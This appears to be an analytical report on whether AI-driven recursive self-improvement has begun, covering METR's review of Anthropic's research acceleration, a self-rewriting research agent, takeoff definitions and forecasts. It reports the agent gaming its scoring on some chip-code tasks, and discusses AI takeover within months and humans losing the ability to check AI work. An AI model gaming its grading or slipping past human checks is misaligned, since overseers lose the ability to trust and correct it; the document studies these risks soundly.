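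Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. There were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). So people were still in charge of the research when the doubling happened.

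METR lists reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the index has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in the real world. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

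### The missing evidence

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers to speed up. That risk is real, but the removal means that the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, including the 80 per cent figure. One reason to trust it is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and researchers may be less careful with evidence that confirms what they expected.

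Anthropic's own statements are a reason to want outside checks. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite confidential version, in which Anthropic's best guess was a factor slightly below 2. The company thought this was probably an overestimate but allowed that the true figure might be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

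METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On the day METR published the review, McCandlish said that Anthropic would release its own analysis of the speed of its progress in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

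### What 80 per cent of the acceleration means

METR's 80 per cent is a share of the extra speed, so it is much larger than AI's share of the research. Call the old pace 1. The pace is now 1.9, so 0.9 of it is new, and AI accounts for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. As a share of the whole,

0.8 × 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 38%

The other 62 per cent is the old pace plus the acceleration with causes other than AI. The table shows how the answer changes across METR's range for the speed and with different guesses about AI's share of the acceleration.

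| Current pace, compared with the old one | AI causes 50% of the acceleration | AI causes 80% | AI causes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 12% | 18% | 23% |
| 1.9 times | 24% | 38% | 47% |
| 3 times | 33% | 53% | 67% |

This calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old pace. Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Code for much of 2025, so AI's real share is probably somewhat higher. The calculation also adds the causes together, but multiplying them instead gives a similar middle figure of 40 per cent.

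The 38 per cent is an estimate of how much progress Anthropic would lose without AI. As with the company whose AI doubled its output, the figure does not measure how much Anthropic would lose without its researchers. That loss would presumably be far greater if AI still works mainly as an assistant.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) derives this in three steps.

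If compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to become more than twice as fast, as in the example from Anthropic's policy. Cotra puts the figure at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes. Algorithmic progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes ever more labour. Cotra roughly guesses that researchers now need to be about 10 times as productive.

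In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about 12 times, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with the model Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought, and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

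The match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation could have given very different answers. Squaring assumes that labour has a weight of one half, but published estimates of λ vary so widely that tripling the pace of algorithmic progress could take anywhere from 2.2 to 39 times the labour. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

Even a true tenfold gain would not show whether AI development still needs people. Cotra compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. The researchers are still in the bubble, and they may be indispensable.

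### OpenAI's record and the role of compute

OpenAI's published goals were to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. The intern would still need a person to set its work and judge it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI claims strong progress towards the full researcher.

On 22 November, OpenAI also published a record of its base models' pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on its own code. METR calculated from these data that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

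This change is striking, but it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 1.9, because a point of loss isn't equivalent to a point on a capability index. The record also doesn't show what caused it. More compute, better data and better algorithms all lower the loss, and the algorithms could come from people or from AI.

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the growth in capability in recent years, which fits METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so an automated laboratory could have efficient models and still lack enough chips for its experiments.

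### An agent that rewrites its own code

None of these company records shows an AI improving itself without people. A small experiment from September comes closer. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built a system called AIDE² at the company Weco AI (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). One agent works on set research tasks, such as training a model to hit a target score. Another agent rewrites the first one's program, including how it chooses ideas to pursue and what it remembers. Each new version gets the same budget and is graded on data it can't see. If it beats the best version so far, the next rewrite starts from that version.

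In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had spent two years developing. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which the original tasks had not covered. On tasks that involved writing fast code for AI chips, it exploited the scoring in 32 per cent of cases, down from 55 per cent, though nobody had selected for that.

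People chose the tasks and the grading, but nobody reviewed the rewrites during the run, so the loop was closed. It was also narrow, because AIDE² changed only the program around the language models. Every version used the same models, with the same underlying ability.

The recursion was incomplete as well. The engineers' own agent did the rewriting throughout. It kept producing better research agents, but none of them replaced it. The main run was therefore not RSI under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, which requires the improved system to make the next improvement.

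Srikanth and colleagues tested this missing step separately. They had the version from step 47 do the rewriting in three new runs of 50 steps, and compared these with three runs driven by the engineers' agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the other. The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps instead of 40, which might mean it was a more efficient improver. But they call the result inconclusive because there were only three runs on each side, and more would have cost too much.

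The main run shows no obvious acceleration either. The system accepted its first two improvements within six steps and needed another 79 for the remaining five. Two repeat runs accepted only two and four improvements. This looks more like a search gradually running out of easy improvements than the start of an explosion, but it would be unfair to expect one when the part of the agent that makes the improvements stays the same.

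### Figures that companies could publish

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose records that could answer some of the remaining questions. They point out that most benchmarks test software engineering rather than choosing what to study, and that a good score may not mean faster work inside a company. They would track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its computing power, and what share of its research budget goes to capital rather than labour.

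Records of how researchers spend their time would help settle the argument about code. If Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding and now spend 17 per cent, Kwa's model implies that AI has made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, but that code is a poor substitute for other work. If they still spend half their time coding, the model implies that code and other work substitute for each other fairly well. Financial records would give a rough value for the weight of AI labour in research.

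Other proposed records concern control. Companies would list what their AI systems have permission to do, count the high-stakes decisions those systems make, and check afterwards how many AI errors human reviewers missed. These figures need to be read together, because AI making more of the important decisions might be fine if its work is reliable, but is much more worrying if defects are also rising. Since companies will not want rivals to see all this, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest reporting the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry.

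## Late 2026: whether takeoff has begun under each definition

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and people were still directing the research. This is RSI by the feedback definition but not by the no-human-research definition. Whether a takeoff has also begun depends on the definition of takeoff, because writers have used the word for different events.

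### Where a takeoff starts and ends

Takeoff as Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* has probably not begun. He meant the passage from AI at roughly human level in general to AI far beyond it. The start is hard to date because current models are so uneven. AI is well past human level in some fields, and *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, mentions a mathematical problem that AI helped to settle after people had failed for 87 years. But according to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

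Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff by world economic output instead. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes before any four-year doubling is complete. Takeoff has not begun by this measure. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and the world economy usually grows by about 3 per cent.

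In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, takeoff begins when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, and ends at 100 per cent. Because this definition depends on what AI could do, takeoff could begin while everybody still had a job. It may well have begun, though it is hard to be sure without a count of the tasks. Davidson's model updated an older forecast by Cotra. Adding RSI to that forecast moved its median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

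Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, has also described a transition within AI research, measured by comparing how much progress responds to more AI labour with how much it responds to more human labour. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, these responses are a and 1 − a, so hiring more people makes hardly any difference once a is close to 1. This is the most useful of the four measures for judging how far people have left AI development, but companies have not published the figures needed to calculate it.

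A takeoff inside a laboratory could come years before one in the economy. Toner and colleagues report that some participants at the Georgetown workshop thought AI able to automate its own research would obviously be good at most other things too. Others expected each new field to need its own expensive data. They disagreed partly about how many examples a model needs to learn a new task, and partly about how often a field depends on trial and error, where each experiment has to wait for the last. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, sided with the second group in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published by Normal Tech. He takes RSI seriously, but argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, AI companies could replace all their researchers with AI long before Christiano's takeoff.

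### The five definitions in December 2026

| Definition | What counts as the start | Had it happened by December 2026? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | AI measurably helps to build the next AI | Yes | Little doubt remains, at least at Anthropic |
| Majority | AI does, or gets credit for, more than half of AI research | Yes by lines of code; no by tasks led or share of progress | An agreed way of counting |
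| No-human-research | AI does all AI research | No known case | A new frontier model that no researcher helped to plan, build or check |
| No-human-labour | Machines do all AI production as well | No | Chip supply, power and repairs that continue without workers |
| Speed | Progress reaches a set multiple of an earlier rate | At twice the old rate, probably at Anthropic; at five times, no good evidence | Scores of the next few models, and the evidence that Anthropic removed |

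The feedback definition gives the clearest but least useful answer. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Under the feedback definition these signs are not early, because Thickstun would say the process has gone on for years. The start of that process can't mark the beginning of a takeoff, because nobody can date it and it made no visible difference at the time.

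Under the majority definition, whether takeoff has begun at Anthropic depends on what is measured. Claude writes over 80 per cent of the company's merged code, but leads 26 per cent of its research and development and accounts for perhaps 38 per cent of its current pace. More data would not settle which measure is right.

The difficulty with the no-human-research definition is that a company may not let its AI do all the research it can do. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successor without people but might be able to in the near future. He also called doing so "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". If Anthropic follows that advice, its AI could have the ability for a year while people still did some of the research. Anthropic's own definition would count that as RSI, but the no-human-research definition would not.

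Secrecy is another reason for caution. The Indian Express reports that METR saw three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished between July and October. People were still in charge of the company's research. No outsider has published a comparable study of the other companies, so there could be a more automated laboratory that the public doesn't know about.

Whether takeoff has begun under the speed definition depends on how large a speedup is required and what is being measured. OpenAI's safety rules set the threshold at model generations arriving five times as fast as before, and nobody has shown that they now do. The loss of OpenAI's base models has recently fallen about seven times as fast as before, which would pass a fivefold test if loss were the measure.

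### Twice the pace with people still directing

Anthropic is the hardest real case to judge. On 6 November, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, which requires that the pace has doubled and that automation is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in its study of Anthropic and had not seen the removed evidence.

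Her reading is reasonable, but it is a close call. METR's central figure of 1.9 is slightly short of 2. If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the old one. However, the policy requires AI to cause only a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to bring further acceleration, and METR saw a significant risk of that.

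Anthropic reached the same verdict as Cotra four days later, but for a different reason. In a filing for its stock market listing, it said that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Anthropic hasn't said that the doubling has already happened.

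The philosopher Toby Ord doubts the figure itself. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on evidence other than test scores, which were the only part Anthropic let it publish. That is a fair answer, but outsiders cannot check the rest. Rodriguez adds that the speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up.

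Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. This counts against the forecasts more than against METR's finding, because progress could double and still fall short of an extreme prediction. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind. Still, the evidence suggests that a doubling on tidy, gradable tasks may mean a smaller change in researchers' actual work.

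Even a confirmed doubling could be either the start of a takeoff or just a faster steady pace. At a steady doubled pace, progress that used to take eight years would take four. In the scenario Rodriguez describes, the speed-up keeps growing, so the first two years' worth of progress takes one year, the next two years' worth takes six months, and the following two blocks take three months and six weeks. All eight years' worth takes less than two years.

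The two paths separate fairly soon. If Anthropic made as much progress between October 2025 and October 2026 as used to take two years, it would make that much progress again by about April 2027 on the growing path and October 2027 on the steady one. Test scores are noisy, so one strong model in the spring would not be enough to show which path Anthropic is on. People could still be directing the research on either path, at least at first. But by the last step of the growing path, they would have six weeks to make the decisions that used to be spread over two years, so they would have to leave most of those decisions to AI or slow the research down.

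### What the forecasters are predicting

Forecasts of "RSI" or "full automation" often refer to different events, so the dates mean little until the events are clear.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, April 2026 | AI research adequacy: AI alone makes some progress | By about 2028 |
| Cotra, April 2026 | AI research parity: losing the AI hurts more than losing the people | About 2030 |
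| Cotra, April 2026 | AI research supremacy: removing the people raises output | About 2031 |
| Jack Clark, June 2026 | AI can design, build and train a better successor by itself | "In the near future" |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher exists | By March 2028 (a goal) |
| Elon Musk, March 2026 | xAI's model improvement is fully automated | Possibly by the end of 2026, no later than 2027 |
| Benjamin Todd, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
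| Benjamin Todd, November 2026 | Anthropic's research is close to full automation | Plausibly the end of 2027 |

Cotra's dates are approximate, since her post on Planned Obsolescence gives only rough intervals in its text.

Todd forecasts that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research in mid-2027, about three years before Cotra's date for parity. The two forecasts are compatible because Claude could lead most tasks while people corrected it throughout, and the research could still stop within weeks if those people left. Todd's forecast is therefore close to the majority definition, and it could come true before AI had even reached adequacy.

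His date for near-full automation conflicts with Cotra's April forecast. A laboratory close to full automation should nearly pass her 25 per cent test, which she places somewhat beyond parity, and so in about 2030 or 2031. The two forecasts therefore differ by roughly three years on nearly the same event. Part of the difference may be because METR's findings appeared between the two forecasts. Cotra now says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, though that is not her own forecast. Todd has also changed his view since earlier in 2026, when he wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell.

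Musk's dates are close to Todd's, but they are for a different company, xAI. In March he told an interviewer that people there were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" and that full automation had not yet arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times. His target also depends on whether people are involved in practice, so xAI could meet it by removing its researchers too early, though it would probably make worse models.

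OpenAI's goal is compatible with nearly all the other dates. Its "research intern", announced in September, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. An automated researcher would be more independent, but OpenAI could build one and keep its whole staff. The company has said that it should not necessarily pursue rapid RSI. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* reports Clark's prediction, which is also about what AI will be able to do. Its timing is so vague that it conflicts only with the view that the event is far off or impossible.

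After METR's report, several people gave odds for more extreme events. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. A superintelligence could presumably do AI research without people, so this estimate implies at least the same chance that AI gains that ability within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent. These two estimates are consistent with each other but not with Cotra's April dates. Once these events are distinguished, the remaining disagreement is about when AI could do without researchers, with estimates ranging from about 2027 to the early 2030s.

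### Why the same data fit an explosion and a plateau

More data may not end that disagreement. The Georgetown workshop brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts for a day and a half in July 2025. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works:

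- Explosion: AI takes over more and more of the research, and productivity rises to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times that of people alone. Human involvement falls towards zero.
- Fizzle: AI takes over more and more of the research here too, but each round of work yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off early.
- Amdahl's law: AI takes over some activities, and the rest hold back the whole. People stay closely involved and the pace stays manageable.
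- Expanding pie: each time AI takes over some work, further progress turns out to need a new kind of contribution from people. Progress may be very fast, and people remain central.

Two of these are exceptions to the usual link between people leaving AI research and progress speeding up. In a fizzle, a company could automate all its research without getting a takeoff. With an expanding pie, it could get something like a takeoff but always need its researchers.

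All four look much the same early on. When a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress blamed a basic limit on its intelligence. Others blamed poor software tools and expected the model to catch up once somebody fixed them, which they thought would happen soon. When AI takes over more tasks, one group expects those tasks to help automate the rest, while the other replies that they were the easiest to describe and grade. METR did not find a major bottleneck at Anthropic, but this fits both views because there may be none or it may not have begun to matter yet.

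Some observations would still help. Researchers continuing to move to new kinds of work that AI can't do would favour the expanding pie. If companies use more of their compute for experiments that AI designed, they presumably trust its research taste. Headcount is less helpful, because a company might sideline researchers long before it dismisses them. Tests of strategy and leadership would be the most relevant, but the workshop participants knew of none, and AI might begin to pass them only shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing them, since that may indicate how long the last step will take.

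Evidence can at least change people's timelines. Ryan Greenblatt, whose name is on the workshop report, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. After reading METR's findings, he said he had been seriously wrong and moved towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years. The workshop broadly agreed that an explosion was possible, so he changed his mind only about the timing.

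*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found similar agreement in interviews from the same summer with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities. All but two said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). Twenty named it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about when it might happen and what rules would help. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies.

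The company researchers could see unreleased models, which is a reason to give their view more weight. But they had also chosen to work at companies trying to automate research, so they may have been more inclined to believe in it from the start. Twenty-five people are too few to tell these explanations apart. The interviews also took place before Anthropic's acceleration, so the academics might answer differently now.

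Seventeen of the 25 predicted that companies or governments would increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, and that prediction already looks right. In November 2026, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. If such pauses become normal, the public will find it harder to tell when any of the five definitions has been met.

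### Danger before people have left

The workshop identified two ways automated research makes AI more dangerous, and both begin well before full automation. People understand less of the work as AI does more of it, and faster progress leaves them less time to notice a problem before the next model arrives. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR maintained its objection that Anthropic had overlooked the period before full automation. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and has called for a pause. A takeover that soon would probably happen at companies that still employed their researchers.

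People who still direct the research can stop it, and there is recent evidence that they will. Anthropic has delayed the main training run for its next model from November until at least January to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. No incident forced the delay, and Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied. OpenAI's two-week pause, by contrast, followed a break-in. If every researcher had left, managers could still cut off the money or the power, but they would have fewer people who could tell them when to.

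However, people can only stop a problem that they notice. Anthropic has told investors that it previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. It also warned that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its work, which could become difficult for any group of people to understand and control. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that checking everything AI does slows the research down, but that people who don't check may hand AI the power to take over.

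Suppose Larkfield's three researchers need two months to properly check what used to be a year of progress. If the pace doubles, they spend four months a year on checking. At six times the old pace, checking takes the whole year, and beyond that they have to hold the AI back or approve work they haven't understood. The reply is therefore strong at Anthropic's present pace but would weaken as the pace rose, even if nobody left.

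The companies also have to be willing to stop. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Two or three such delays could erase a company's lead. A legal waiting period would remove much of this disadvantage by making American competitors wait too. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would enforce the wait. That is a fair objection to giving one regulator so much power, but without such a rule, the companies that lose most by stopping would still decide whether to stop.
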